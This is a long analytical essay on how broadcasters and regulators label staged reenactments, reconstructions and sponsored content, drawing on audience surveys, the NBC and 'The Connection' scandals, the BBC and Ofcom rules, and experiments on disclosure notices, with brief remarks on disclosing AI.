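The Los Angeles Times' *Viewers Found to Confuse TV Entertainment With News* reported that about 18% of respondents considered *Yesterday, Today & Tomorrow* news and 14% considered it entertainment when NBC's news division was still producing it. Most did not know the series well enough to answer.

These answers show that a programme's official category is a poor substitute for a label. If half the audience considers a programme news, telling them that it comes from the entertainment side will not explain which scenes are staged. The answers do not measure whether people recognised acting, because *America's Most Wanted* dealt with real crimes, and someone could reasonably call it news while knowing that actors were playing the robbers.

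Times Mirror also asked its 1,250 respondents about reenactments in news programmes that label them properly, and 49% approved while 44% disapproved. Each figure had a margin of error of four points, so the public was more or less evenly divided. Approval was much higher among people under 30 (64%) than among those aged 50 or over (35%). Older people were also more likely to have seen the Bloch pictures or heard about the controversy (42% compared with 23%), but the survey can't show whether that made them disapprove.

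The 44% objected even though they were asked about properly labelled reenactments. Some may have doubted that a label would work in practice. Others may have thought that acting has no place in news even when every viewer knows it is acting, in which case better captions would not satisfy them.

### Avoid the technique or label it

American journalists' organisations differ on reenactments. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), which has nearly five thousand members, chose labelling. Its *Code of Ethics* (2014) reads, "Clearly label illustrations and re-enactments." That line doesn't discourage newsrooms from staging scenes, as long as they label them clearly.

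The Radio Television Digital News Association (RTDNA), which represents broadcast and digital journalists, leans towards avoiding reenactments. Its *Code of Ethics*, adopted in June 2015, warns that staging and dramatisation can confuse or fool audiences "even when labeled as such". The code accepts them only when journalists cannot adequately tell a story "of great significance" in another way and clearly explain any creative liberties they take.

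The two organisations have roughly swapped positions. Under SPJ's previous code, from 1996, journalists were supposed to avoid misleading reenactments and to label any reenactment a story needed. The 2014 revision kept the labelling rule but dropped the warning against misleading reenactments. Under RTDNA's older code, which Potter quotes, journalists were only supposed to avoid presenting reenacted images or sounds "without informing the public".

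SPJ's wording may have changed again. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) describes a draft revision that SPJ published in August 2026, before an October convention where members could debate it. Neither SPJ's code nor RTDNA's is law. SPJ describes its code as legally unenforceable, and RTDNA offers its own as help with decisions. British broadcasters, by contrast, have a regulator that can enforce its rules on reconstructions.

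The two answers lead to very different judgments of the Bloch report. Under SPJ's wording, the 7 p.m. feed was probably acceptable, because the pictures carried the caption while they were on screen. RTDNA would first ask whether the pictures were necessary. A spy scandal is a significant story, but McWethy could have told it adequately by saying that sources had described a tape. On that reading, the pictures should not have aired, and the associate director would not have needed to add a caption.

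The main advantage of avoiding reenactments is not having to rely on a label, which can fail in several ways. The drawback is that some events leave no pictures. A journalist may need to show how a killer got through a locked door, and a staged sequence could explain it better than two minutes of description. RTDNA's exception allows for this, but journalists who are on deadline and want to stage a dramatic scene will tend to judge their own stories significant enough to qualify.

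A ban also works only to the extent that newsrooms follow it. Potter found that three Memphis stations used re-creations in crime stories during the November 2003 ratings period, and that one did so more than once and did not always tell viewers. Viewers who expect no staging in the news have less reason to look for a label, so secretly breaking a ban could mislead them more than showing a reenactment on a programme known for using them.

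Telling stations to label reenactments or to avoid them leaves open what counts as staging. When KLAS-TV in Las Vegas obtained silent security-camera video of a fatal casino robbery, the station added the sounds of slot machines and gunshots. A caption reading "reenactment" would have wrongly described the genuine pictures as staged, so the station would have needed a label like "sound added". In Denver, an editor at KUSA-TV added an artificial twinkle to a diamond ring and assumed it looked too phony for anyone to think it was real. The news director disagreed and ruled that the station would not manipulate video without making it clear to viewers.

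### What labels do to credibility

Newsrooms object to labels on practical grounds, because a viewer who sees "simulation" may trust the whole story less. Slattery and Tiedge (1992) tested this by comparing credibility scores for a television news story containing staged video, with and without labels. When it was the only labelled story in the newscast, they found no significant difference. When the newscast contained a second labelled story, it scored significantly lower with labels than without. The unlabelled stories in the same newscast did not lose credibility in either case.

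This is fairly reassuring for a news director. An occasional label seems to do little harm, and even two labels do not make viewers doubt the rest of the programme. However, the experiment found no significant difference, and it could have missed a small one. The result also does not cover a magazine series that stages something every week, and the finding about the second label suggests that such a series would do worse.

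The study measured how credible viewers found a story, but not whether they understood what was staged. Viewers who believed a labelled story may have read the label, understood that some pictures were staged, and decided that the facts were sound anyway. Or they may never have noticed the label, in which case it would not have affected the story's credibility and would be a nominal notice.

Some invented figures show how inattention alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that everyone who notices a label marks the story down by one point on a five-point scale, and that everyone else ignores it. If one viewer in five notices a single label, the average score falls by 0.2 points, which a modest experiment might not detect. If a second labelled story draws attention to the labels and three viewers in five now notice, the average falls by 0.6:

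0.20 × 1 = 0.2  
0.60 × 1 = 0.6

But the pattern could also arise if all viewers noticed the first label and forgave the staging, then took a second label as a sign that the programme often staged scenes. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask viewers afterwards which pictures were staged.

Experiments on a different kind of label, one that tells viewers who supplied a video, offer some evidence. A video news release is a film that publicists make to look like a news report and give to television stations, which may broadcast it as part of the news. Viewers often misidentify the source when it isn't disclosed. In one test, 157 people each watched three stories in the style of local news and guessed where the video came from. They were wrong 46% of the time about publicists' video, compared with 29% for network video and 20% for video that the local station had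 shot. The researchers recruited people through acquaintances, so the percentages may not hold for the general public, but the ranking is plausible because publicists design these films to pass as news.

*Social utility theory* (Wood, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes a study in which some participants read about video news releases and some saw one with a label in a newscast. Those who did both were the most likely to recognise where the story came from and the least likely to find it credible. This fits the idea that a label does little harm to a story's credibility when few people take it in. However, neither the reading nor the label changed what participants thought of the message or the company behind it.

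That result also complicates the newsroom's objection, because some of the credibility a good label removes is credibility the story did not deserve. A viewer who learns that a company supplied the pictures probably should believe the story a little less, just as a viewer of the Bloch report should not have treated two staged stills as evidence.

Not every study fits this pattern. In *Video News Releases and the Public*, Tewksbury, Jensen and Coe (2011) also put on-screen labels on publicists' video. They concluded that audiences might not consider the video's presence when judging the story, the programme or the company that made the video, but found evidence that audiences worried about the practice and supported labels. People can sincerely want a label and then not use it, so the 49% approval of labelled reenactments in 1989 does not show that those people would have spotted one.

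Two online experiments on text suggest that inattention is the most likely explanation for at least some of these null results. In *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) tested labels identifying the type of news story. Readers paid little attention to the labels, which did not change how credible they found the stories. In the second experiment, readers found a label that explained the story type easier to recall than an ordinary one, and those who saw it were better at identifying which label the story should have. A television caption has less room and disappears sooner, but a newsreader could explain a reenactment in one sentence: "We haven't seen the tape, so our own staff made these pictures to show what sources described." That would also come close to the clear explanation that RTDNA asks for.

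### The cost of being found out

A newsroom that leaves out a label risks exposure, and NBC's case offers a measure of the damage. Its newsmagazine *Dateline NBC* showed a General Motors truck exploding, and the network later admitted that it had staged the explosion. NBC News had given up re-creations as a news format about three years earlier. In February 1993, shortly after the admission, pollsters asked 2,001 adults to rate news organisations on a scale from 1 (believe almost nothing) to 4 (believe all or most). *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993), from the Times Mirror Center for The People & The Press, compares the answers with those from earlier surveys.

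| Share giving a rating of 3 or 4 | June 1985 | August 1989 | February 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 82% | 79% | 73% |
| ABC News | 83% | 76% | 76% |
| CBS News | 84% | 74% | 75% |

NBC fell six points after August 1989 while its two rivals barely moved, so a general loss of faith in television news does not explain the drop. The share giving NBC a low rating of 1 or 2 rose from 16% to 24%. People marked the network down even though they had little regard for General Motors, the company it had wronged. Only 25% gave the company's head a high rating, and 60% gave him a low one.

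NBC's six-point drop is probably larger than an ordinary unlabelled reenactment would cause, because NBC had staged evidence against a named company and the scandal was fresh when the pollsters called. The August 1989 survey, taken within weeks of ABC's Bloch report, allows a rough check on a milder case. ABC was seven points lower than in 1985, but CBS had fallen by ten without airing the reenactment. These figures show no clear damage to ABC's reputation from its late caption, though other changes in the four years between surveys could have masked a substantial effect.

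Labelling also did narrower damage than NBC's admission. In Slattery and Tiedge's experiment, labels lowered the credibility of a staged story without affecting the unlabelled stories around it. NBC's admission lowered the rating of the whole news organisation, including reporters who had not worked on the truck story. Comparing a story's score with a network's rating is inexact, but a news director would surely prefer to lose credibility on a single story.

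A newsroom that airs an unlabelled reenactment may never be exposed. Scott Jensen, a television photojournalist whom Potter quotes, complained that colleagues are almost never punished for staging, while newspapers fire photographers who do it. If he is right, a newsroom that considered only its reputation might often skip the label and risk being exposed. The stronger reason for labelling is that viewers of the 6:30 feed thought, or could easily have thought, that they had watched a diplomat hand over a briefcase.

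## British rules on reconstructions after "The Connection"

British broadcasters that pass off staged scenes as real risk a fine as well as their reputation. On 18 December 1998 the Independent Television Commission (ITC), which then regulated commercial television, fined Central Independent Television £2 million for doing so in "The Connection", a documentary about drug smuggling. The ITC had fined a terrestrial television company only once before, when Granada paid £500,000 for undue prominence (in effect, free advertising) on a daytime show (ITC, 1998).

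### The staged scenes

Carlton made "The Connection", and its sister company Central broadcast it across the ITV network on 15 October 1996. The film appeared to follow heroin along a new route from Colombia to Britain. *Documentary and Truth on Television* (Ellis, 2005) reports that it won eight awards and sold to 14 countries. Over three days in May 1998, the Guardian reported that the film was largely fake. The ITC insisted on an inquiry, which Carlton set up under Michael Beloff, a senior barrister, and John Wilson, a former controller of editorial policy at the BBC. Central eventually admitted the breaches.

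| What viewers saw | What the ITC found |
|---|---|
| A cartel leader giving an interview at a secret location | A retired bank cashier with low-level drug connections, in the producer's hotel bedroom |
| Drug-runners with heroin | People acting the parts, with sweets |
| A courier on a mission for the cartel | The cartel arranged nothing, and the producer paid for the air ticket |
| The courier flying to London with drugs | The courier boarded a plane but never left Colombia; the second half of the flight dates from six months later, and nobody was carrying drugs |
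| The courier getting through Heathrow | Officials detained the courier and ordered a return home |

The ITC considered eleven possible breaches of its code and upheld ten. The eleventh concerned a raid on a cartel leader's house, which turned out to be genuine. Sir Robin Biggam, the ITC's chairman, said the size of the fine reflected the scale of the film's ambition and how far it had deceived viewers as a result. The ITC also ordered Central to broadcast an apology and had seriously considered shortening the company's licence.

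A "Reconstruction" caption would not have fixed most of these problems. Viewers would have known they were watching actors, but they would still have believed that real smugglers had done the same things, and there was no evidence for the heroin route. An accurate caption would have said that the footage showed actors with sweets, which would have left Carlton without a story.

The ITC's code had one section on respect for the truth and another requiring on-screen labels for reconstructions, and the ten breaches fell under one or both. The documentary historian Brian Winston thought the labelling rule hopelessly vague. In *The Primrose Path* (1999), he agrees that the fabrications were inexcusable but objects that the ITC treated ordinary film-making as the same offence. Editors routinely join shots of two flights to make one journey, for example, and the Guardian seemed as shocked by that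 as by the fake heroin.

The two flights would not matter in a travel film. "The Connection", though, used the journey as proof that a courier could bring heroin into Britain, when officials at Heathrow had stopped the real courier. Whether a production technique is harmless depends on what the film uses it to prove, so a list of acceptable techniques would not have settled this case.

A labelling rule also works only if someone who can add the label knows the scene is staged. The Independent reported that the inquiry put most of the blame on the director, Marc de Beaufort. The inquiry could not prove he knew that the supposed couriers were paid actors, only that he ought to have known. Winston believes that the production team systematically misled the executive producer. Biggam warned other broadcasters about filming far from management's supervision and giving key jobs to people with little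 television experience.

### Which actions need a label

The BBC faced a much milder embarrassment that spring, when it acknowledged that "Driving School", its hit series about learner drivers, contained some reconstructed material. Viewers had seen Maureen Rees, who had failed her test many times, get up at 4 a.m. to practise. According to Winston, the crew apparently filmed her later in the day and changed the alarm clock.

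Viewers who believed the scene of Rees getting up at four before her test learned something true about her if she really did that, but were misled about her character if the crew made it up. Winston complains that the newspapers ignored this difference by lumping together scenes that had happened, scenes that could have happened and scenes that never could.

The BBC's rules depend instead on how much a scene matters to the story. The BBC published the current edition of its Editorial Guidelines in June 2025, after a consultation, and it took effect that September. *Section 3*, on accuracy, allows producers to ask people to "repeat insignificant actions or perform an everyday activity". Producers should not normally stage or restage anything "significant to the development of the action or narrative" unless they signal it clearly or use a reconstruction. An earlier edition applied this rule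 only to news and factual programmes. The BBC has since extended it to some factual entertainment, a category that would probably include "Driving School".

If Rees had walked into the test centre a second time because the camera missed her, the BBC would not need to tell anyone. The alarm clock scene is harder to judge. It lasted only a few seconds, but the series was about how much she wanted to pass, and practising at 4 a.m. suggested that she wanted it badly.

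Producers may also not know during filming which actions will be significant. A director might ask a learner to open an envelope again because the first shot was out of focus, and weeks later an editor might build the whole episode around that envelope. By then, perhaps nobody in the editing room knows that she opened it twice. To apply the BBC's test properly, a producer would need notes from the shoot on which actions people repeated.

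An older BBC World Service page, *Staging events and reconstructions*, defined a reconstruction as an event restaged for the camera or microphone when the programme team "was not present" the first time. Under a separate rule, the programme also had to make clear if the team had asked people to re-enact a significant event.

A crew that watched two people shake hands and asked them to do it again can compare the second handshake with the first, while a crew that wasn't there has to rely on documents or memories, which may be wrong. The current guidelines no longer mention whether the team was present, but they say that reconstructions should normally rest on "a substantial and verifiable body of evidence". The sweets in "The Connection" would fail that test however they were captioned.

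The World Service page also covered realistic scenes that producers invent from several real cases, such as a typical break-in for a programme about burglary. The page required programmes to make clear that such a scene does not reconstruct any one case. The caption "Reconstruction" would wrongly suggest that it does.

On news, the BBC is closer to the American broadcast journalists who would rather avoid reenactments than label them. Its news programmes should not normally stage reconstructions of current events, because these might confuse the audience. The programmes may still report on reconstructions staged by others, such as when the police restage a crime to find witnesses.

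### Captions, narration and repetition

In 1998 the BBC told producers to identify reconstructions clearly and added that "repeated labelling may be necessary" (Gibson, 1998, *BBC tackles documentary 'cheating'*). People in its factual departments felt that interpretations of the guidelines varied across the corporation. The 2025 edition instead specifies the result, which is that it should be obvious to the audience "where a reconstruction begins and ends".

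That standard is demanding, and it addresses the problem of applying a label to the right content. A caption that appears for five seconds at the start of a scene shows where the reconstruction begins but not where it ends. ABC's late caption in the Bloch report would have failed to mark either point. A caption that stays up until the scene ends meets the standard if it appears when the scene begins, and so might a narrator who introduces the scene and then says when the film returns to real footage.

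The ITC's code required a label on screen. The BBC also accepts spoken labels, which leave more room to explain what a scene is based on but don't reach viewers who switch on later. The BBC asks for a similar explanation when its programmes use AI. Its guidelines say the audience should know that AI was involved and suggest that it may help to explain how and why.

Programme-makers can fairly object that a caption left on screen throughout a tense scene spoils it by drawing viewers' attention from the story to the production. EU law makes some allowance for this in creative works that contain deep fakes. The BBC lets producers identify a reconstruction with sounds or images, "such as slow motion or grading" (altering the colours), instead of a caption.

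Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) supports part of the objection in its advice on programmes that make claims about health or money. It says that one warning at the beginning or end of a long programme may not be enough, but a message that scrolls across the screen throughout may lose impact if viewers see it too much. A warning also does little good if the programme strongly contradicts it. The remarks concern advice to see a doctor, so they don't show that viewers stop noticing a small "Reconstruction" caption. They do suggest a compromise of labelling each reconstruction when it starts and again after an advertising break.

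Ofcom, which later took over the ITC's work, has no general rule that reconstructions must carry a label. Under its rule 2.2, factual programmes "must not materially mislead the audience", but broadcasters choose how to comply, as they do under its rule on simulated news. News has separate rules on accuracy. According to the guidance, rule 2.2 covers misleading content that causes harm or offence, and Ofcom will not consider complaints about inaccuracy alone. Ofcom considers the context, the editorial approach and the nature of the misleading material, but above all its actual or potential effect.

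This partly answers another of Winston's objections. He argued that the ITC had fined Central without showing that the film harmed anyone, and asked whether viewers were supposed to have gone out looking for the heroin. Under the American rule on hoaxes, a regulator would have had to show substantial public harm. Ofcom's test is looser because a potential effect can be enough, but Ofcom does at least consider what difference the deception made.

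A broadcaster can break rule 2.2 without staging anything. Ofcom's *Decision* (2025) sanctioned the BBC for a documentary that did not disclose facts about its narrator and his family background. Ofcom thought viewers might have needed those facts to judge him and what he told them. Accurate labels on every reconstruction would not have helped, because the missing information was about the narrator.

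Channel 4 has a simpler rule, which is that staff must identify all reconstructions. After the rogue builders in its documentary "Rogue Males" turned out, earlier in 1998, to be out-of-work actors, the channel apologised to viewers and reminded staff of the rule. The reminder came too late for "Chickens", a film about young male prostitutes in Glasgow that Channel 4 had broadcast in 1997. In February 1999 a researcher revealed that the men shown picking up the boys were members of the production team, and the ITC fined the channel £150,000.

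### Whether viewers recognise a reconstruction without a label

The BBC's alternatives to a caption work only if viewers know what they mean, because the same style can make a scene look staged in one programme and authentic in another. Its *Guidance* on filming the natural world says that producers should normally label a reconstruction, but that an unlabelled one should look different from the rest of the programme, for example by being in slow motion or black and white. A black-and-white sequence would stand out in a wildlife film shot in colour. But ABC's fake pictures of Felix Bloch were also black and white, and the grainy images looked like frames from a hidden camera.

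A viewer who doesn't recognise the convention will probably assume the scene is real. In *Truth claims*, a study of factual television and its audiences, Hill quotes a viewer who expected "a completely honest sight of something happening". Someone with that expectation has no particular reason to look for signs of acting.

British research offers only indirect evidence of how often viewers get this wrong. In 1993 the Broadcasting Standards Council, a watchdog, published a survey in which the polling firm MORI questioned 1,296 people about violence, sex and bad language on television. Researchers at Leeds University then showed video clips to 260 people. According to *TV reconstruction of violence attacked* (Brown, 1993), viewers found violence most acceptable in the news. They found it confusing and less acceptable in crime reconstructions, but accepted the reconstructions in the BBC's "Crimewatch",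 which are meant to help catch criminals.

"Confusing" could mean that viewers couldn't tell acting from real footage, or equally that they recognised the acting but weren't sure whether the programme was meant to inform or entertain. Brown gives no figure for how many people mistook acting for real footage, so the survey is a reason to worry about unlabelled reconstructions but doesn't show how common the problem is.

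A later study suggests that viewers need to know more than that a programme is a drama. The council's successor, the Broadcasting Standards Commission, interviewed 2,000 members of the public as well as police and ambulance workers. The Independent's *TV dramas 'put lives at risk' with misleading medical advice* reported that viewers understood that television dramas were fictitious but expected them to be factually accurate. One emergency worker described a man who insisted he could cut open a patient's throat and use a biro as a breathing tube, because he had seen it on the hospital drama "Casualty".

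He presumably knew that the doctors in "Casualty" were actors, so the caption "drama" would not have corrected his mistake, which was to trust the medicine. The emergency workers' stories don't show how common such mistakes are, but they do show why recognising the genre may not be enough. The problem is worse when a drama portrays real people, because some of what viewers see did happen. The BBC wants such dramas to explain their factual basis or their use of dramatic licence.

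Viewers seem to want this kind of help. In a survey by the magazine Perspective (*Should series like The Crown come with a fiction alert?*), 71% of respondents thought that series like "The Crown", a drama about the British royal family, should carry a "fiction warning", and 12% thought it unnecessary. The 71% didn't necessarily have trouble telling fact from fiction themselves, since someone who knows that a writer made up the Queen's conversations may still want a warning for other viewers.

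The scandals of 1998 and 1999 also changed how people watched. Ellis, who worked as a documentary producer, says that people who lived through the period tend to remember everybody distrusting documentaries and examining them for fakes. Film-makers responded by making their methods more visible, keeping the hasty zooms, fumbled lines and stupid questions they would once have cut as evidence that nobody had planned the scene. Broadcasters also turned to openly artificial formats. "Big Brother", which shut strangers in a house full of cameras, needed no caption saying the situation was contrived, because viewers could see that whenever they tuned in.

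Distrust complicates any test of whether viewers recognise reconstructions, because a viewer who suspects everything will correctly identify every staged scene. In a hypothetical test, a researcher shows people ten staged scenes and ten real ones. Before a scandal, they label an average of five staged scenes and one real scene as staged. Afterwards, the same people's averages rise to eight staged scenes and four real ones.

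Before: 5 staged + 9 real = 14 correct out of 20  
After: 8 staged + 6 real = 14 correct out of 20

The viewer now recognizes 80% of reconstructions, up from 50%, but is right no more often overall because they also mistake more real scenes for reconstructions. A researcher testing whether slow motion works as well as a caption would therefore have to ask about the real scenes too.

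## Advertising and sponsorship notices: wording, length and timing tested

Broadcasters and regulators mostly relied on judgment to decide how to label reconstructions. But researchers have run experiments on notices for product placement, where a company pays for its brand to appear in a programme. They show similar groups of viewers the same programme with different notices, or with none, then ask what the viewers saw and thought.

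EU law requires broadcasters to identify a programme with product placement at its start, at its end and after an advertising break, so viewers who join late can still see the notice. The law doesn't specify the notice's form. *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, 2015) reports that Britain, France and Belgium used a small "PP" logo, while Poland and the Netherlands used a sentence such as "This program contains product placement". American broadcasters had to make only one announcement, and a line in the closing credits was enough.

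The experiments measure whether viewers notice a disclosure, understand it and resist the advertising, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a detective in a police drama drinks from a branded coffee cup while "PP", for "product placement", appears in the corner of the screen. One viewer may notice the letters but have no idea what they mean. Another may know why the cup is there and buy the coffee anyway. Advertisers care most about resistance, because it reduces their sales.

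### How many people notice

*Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviews 21 studies and reports the share of people who remembered a notice after seeing a programme or article that carried one.

| Type of notice | Share who remembered it |
|---|---|
| Product placement notice, television (one study) | 76% |
| Product placement notice, television (another study) | 48% |
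| Label on publicists' video in a newscast (one study) | 47% |
| Label on a magazine advertisement styled as an article | 29% |
| Label on publicists' video in a newscast (another study) | 19% |
| "PP" logo, film | 16% |

Only one of these notices reached a clear majority. The 47% comes from Tewksbury and colleagues' study, which found that labels on publicists' video did not affect how viewers judged a newscast. More than half of the viewers shown a label couldn't remember it, so inattention could explain much of that result.

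Memory is an imperfect measure of noticing, though, because people can read a caption and forget it before they fill in the questionnaire. Boerman and colleagues avoided this problem by recording where viewers looked. They showed 178 students at a Dutch university a shortened episode of a police series in which the brand name Nescafé was visible for a total of 25 seconds. Some students saw no notice, while the others saw a PP logo, a sentence, or both in the upper right corner for six seconds just after the opening titles.

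| | No notice | Logo | Sentence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the notice | n/a | 8% | 88% | 94% |
| Average time spent looking at it | n/a | 0.04 s | 0.90 s | 1.19 s |
| Agreed that the episode contained advertising (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.20 | 5.48 | 5.04 |
| Remembered the brand | 38% | 40% | 60% | 43% |
| Attitude to the brand (1 to 7) | 4.74 | 4.27 | 4.57 | 4.69 |

Eleven in twelve viewers shown the logo never looked at it, and the group as a whole recognised the advertising no better than viewers shown no notice. The sentence worked much better, but it was also bigger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its wording from that of its size.

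On average, viewers who saw the sentence alone recognised the advertising slightly better than those who saw the sentence and logo together, although the difference was not significant. Boerman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the combination worked best, based on a statistical model of an indirect route in which a notice attracts the eye and viewers then look longer at the brand, which helps them recognise it as advertising. Through that route, adding the logo to the sentence raised recognition by 0.11 points on the seven-point scale. On this evidence, I would choose the sentence over the logo and treat the advantage of combining them as unproven.

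Even the sentence got little attention. Viewers who looked at it did so for about one second of the six (0.90 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.0). Reading its five words takes slightly longer than that at an ordinary speed of around four words a second, so some viewers may have read only part of it. They had also agreed to watch in front of an eye tracker, and would probably have looked less at home, where a phone might distract them.

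### Wording

A symbol helps only people who know what it means. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe a study by Tessitore and Geuens in which only 21% of participants knew what the PP logo meant. More people understood it when the experimenters explained it. Explaining a symbol to a whole audience is hard, which is a reason for caution about the icons that the EU has tested for AI-generated content.

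Wording can also make a disclaimer fail. American toy commercials used to carry the disclaimer "some assembly required", and in 1977 Diane Liebert and colleagues tested it on children in kindergarten through second grade (roughly ages five to eight). Fewer than one in four understood it. A plainer version, "you have to put it together", more than doubled that share. Playing the original louder or twice would have done little to help children who didn't know what "assembly" meant.

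For adults, the best evidence on wording comes from Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content*. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, in this case 61 papers on notices in television, films, blogs, games and print. The results are correlations between giving a notice and some outcome. A correlation of 0.20 is equivalent to a gap of 20 percentage points, for example 60% of people recognising an advertisement with a notice and 40% without one. (This assumes equal groups and an outcome that half of all the people reach.)

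Notices correlated more strongly with recognising the content as advertising when they used the word "advertising" (0.42) than when they didn't (0.20). They also correlated more strongly with understanding the intention to persuade when they mentioned it (0.45) than when they didn't (0.20), but this comparison is less reliable because only 6 of its 63 results came from notices that mentioned persuasion. Both comparisons suggest that people are more likely to learn what a notice states outright than what it only implies.

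A vague notice may damage a writer's credibility. Carr and Hayes, whose experiment is also in the 2016 review, showed readers a blog with one of several notices. Readers found the blogger most credible when the notice plainly said that a company had paid for the blogger's review, and least credible when it said only that the blog accepted sponsorship and that this might influence its content. The vague wording gave them a reason for suspicion but no way to tell whether it applied to the post they were reading.

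Stronger wording doesn't always produce more resistance. Dekker and van Reijmersdal showed people part of a television programme in which Oprah Winfrey endorsed a Samsung product. One notice read "This is information from Samsung". Another warned that Samsung was trying to influence viewers and presenting a one-sided view. Overall, neither changed what viewers thought of the brand or how far they accepted its claims. The blunter notice made viewers who already doubted Winfrey more sceptical of the claims, but it didn't affect those who trusted her. A familiar and likeable speaker can apparently outweigh a caption warning against her claims.

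### Length

Doubling the length of a notice seems to matter less than changing its wording. In *Sponsorship disclosure* (2012), Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens divided 116 people into groups that saw a television programme with no notice, a three-second notice (the minimum that regulation required at the time) or a six-second notice. Of the people who saw a notice, 48% remembered it.

The published accounts of this experiment differ slightly. According to its abstract, "especially" the six-second notice helped viewers recognise the advertising. In the 2016 review, two of the same researchers report that three and six seconds worked equally well for recognition and for remembering the brand. By that account, the extra three seconds affected only resistance. Viewers of the longer notice felt more critical of the sponsored item and, as a result, liked the brand less. The researchers suggest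 that six seconds gave people time to think about what they had read.

The researchers analysed only viewers who remembered the notice, so their result describes how a longer notice affects people who take it in, not how many more people take it in. In *How audience and disclosure characteristics influence memory of sponsorship disclosures* (2015), the same researchers found no direct effect of length on whether viewers remembered a notice. Viewers remembered it best when it stayed up longer and they already knew the programme. Viewers absorbed in the programme remembered it less, presumably because they were following the story.

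Eisend and colleagues found no effect of length either, though they had few results to work with. These findings don't show that a persistent label would fail, because even a six-second notice is brief in a fourteen-minute programme, and a viewer who looks away at the wrong moment can miss it just as they could miss a three-second one.

### Before, during or after

Experiments on timing have produced opposite results. In one of them, *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content* (2014), Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens gave viewers a notice before, during or after a sponsored item. A notice before or during the item helped viewers recognise it as advertising, which led them to watch more critically and like the brand less. A notice at the end of the programme had no such effect. This suggests that people can prepare for an advertisement but don't reconsider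 one they have already watched.

Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh had found the reverse a year earlier, in experiments with a television programme and a blog. A notice shown afterwards made people like the brand less, while a notice shown beforehand did not. People who learned late that they had watched an advertisement seem to have corrected their opinion of the brand. Those who learned early may have forgotten the warning by the time the brand appeared.

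Boerman and van Reijmersdal think the wording explains the difference. The notice in the 2014 experiment named the advertiser, Alive Shoes, so viewers knew what to look out for. Campbell and colleagues' notice said only that the programme contained paid product placement, which left viewers to search for it while following the plot. Afterwards they could look back and realise which scene the notice referred to. This explanation is plausible, but Boerman and van Reijmersdal co-wrote one of the conflicting studies, and they did not test the explanation by varying both wording and timing in a single experiment.

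If they are right, an AI system's notice probably resembles the notice that named Alive Shoes. When a caller opens with "I'm an AI", the listener knows exactly what the notice refers to. "Some of our calls use AI" would be closer to the general notice, because the listener still has to work out whether this is one of those calls.

The meta-analysis results on attitudes agree with those of Campbell and colleagues. Notices after the content had a correlation of −0.35 with liking the brand, compared with −0.05 for notices at other times. They also damaged credibility much more. But timing made no significant difference to whether people understood that the content was meant to persuade them. Telling people late may not teach them more than telling them early, but it may make them angrier, perhaps because they feel tricked.

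Timing also affects whether viewers remember the notice. In the 2015 study of memory, viewers were less likely to remember a notice at the beginning of a programme than one in the middle or at the end. That fits the behaviour of the card players of 1938, who ignored the start of the hour. But viewers who saw the notice at the end had less time to forget it before the researchers asked, which could also explain the result.

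### Spoken, shown or both

Experiments give little support to the idea that a notice people can both see and hear works better than one they can only see. Evans and Hoy, whose study is in the 2016 review, tested notices on parents looking at online games that advertise products to children. A notice in sound and text helped the parents recognise the advertising no more than text alone. Tuggle gave viewers of a newscast a spoken label, a written one or both, and found no difference in how credible they thought the newscast was. Because this result is about credibility, it doesn't settle which label viewers understood best.

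In the meta-analysis, purely visual notices correlated more strongly with recognising advertising (0.29) than notices that used sound, alone or with text (0.02). Only 5 of the 50 results came from notices with sound, though, and those studies may have differed in other ways, so I wouldn't conclude that adding speech does harm.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous". Its 2023 guides on endorsements define this as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A notice should at least use the same channel as the claim it qualifies, so a spoken claim should have a spoken notice, and a claim made in both pictures and sound should have a notice in both. The FTC adds that a notice in both at once is more likely to meet the standard. On the internet and in other interactive media, the notice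 should be unavoidable. The FTC's guidelines on sponsored content also cover language, location, repetition and the look of the text, according to *The Effects of Contextual Cues and Visual Clarity in Sponsorship Disclosures* (2022).

The experiments don't refute the FTC's approach, because they mostly tested people who were facing a screen. A laboratory that seats everyone in front of a screen with the volume up leaves out the viewers who most need a second channel, those who are in another room or have muted the television. The matching rule is simpler for a phone call. If a human-sounding voice amounts to a claim to be a person, that claim is made entirely in sound, so a line on the company's website would not correct it.

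The FTC's definition requires a notice to be "difficult to miss" and "easy to understand." It does not require the notice to make people resist the advertisement, which seems right, because an advertiser shouldn't have to prove that its notice lost it customers.

### From understanding to resistance

Eisend and colleagues measured how far the effect of a notice extends. The last column of the table shows their average correlations as percentages, converted using the same assumptions as before.

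| Outcome | Average correlation with a notice | Roughly equivalent to (with notice, without) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the content as advertising | 0.26 | 63%, 37% |
| Understands that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 | 63%, 37% |
| Resists it (scepticism, feeling deceived) | 0.11 | 55%, 45% |
| Likes the brand | −0.11 | 45%, 55% |
| Intends to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 (not significant) | 49%, 51% |

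Notices clearly inform people and make them somewhat more critical, but hardly change what they plan to do. Someone who judged notices by sales would conclude that they don't work. The researchers adjusted the figures for measurement error, which makes the effects look slightly larger, and each row is based on a different set of studies.

The researchers also tested a model of how one outcome leads to another. A notice can help people understand the intention to persuade directly, or it can first help them recognise the advertising, which then leads them to the intention. The direct effect was 0.182. The indirect effect is the product of its two links, 0.255 from notice to recognition and 0.294 from recognition to understanding:

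0.182 + (0.255 × 0.294) ≈ 0.257

About 70% of the effect on understanding was direct. In the same model, recognising the advertising made people remember the brand better but had almost no effect on whether they liked it (−0.02, not significant). Understanding the intention to persuade lowered their opinion of the brand (−0.33). The pooled data can't confirm the order of events the model assumes, since critical people may be quicker to see an intention to persuade. But the model offers one reason why studies of notices so often disagree. If a notice helps people recognise advertising but not the intention to persuade, it may only make them remember the brand better.

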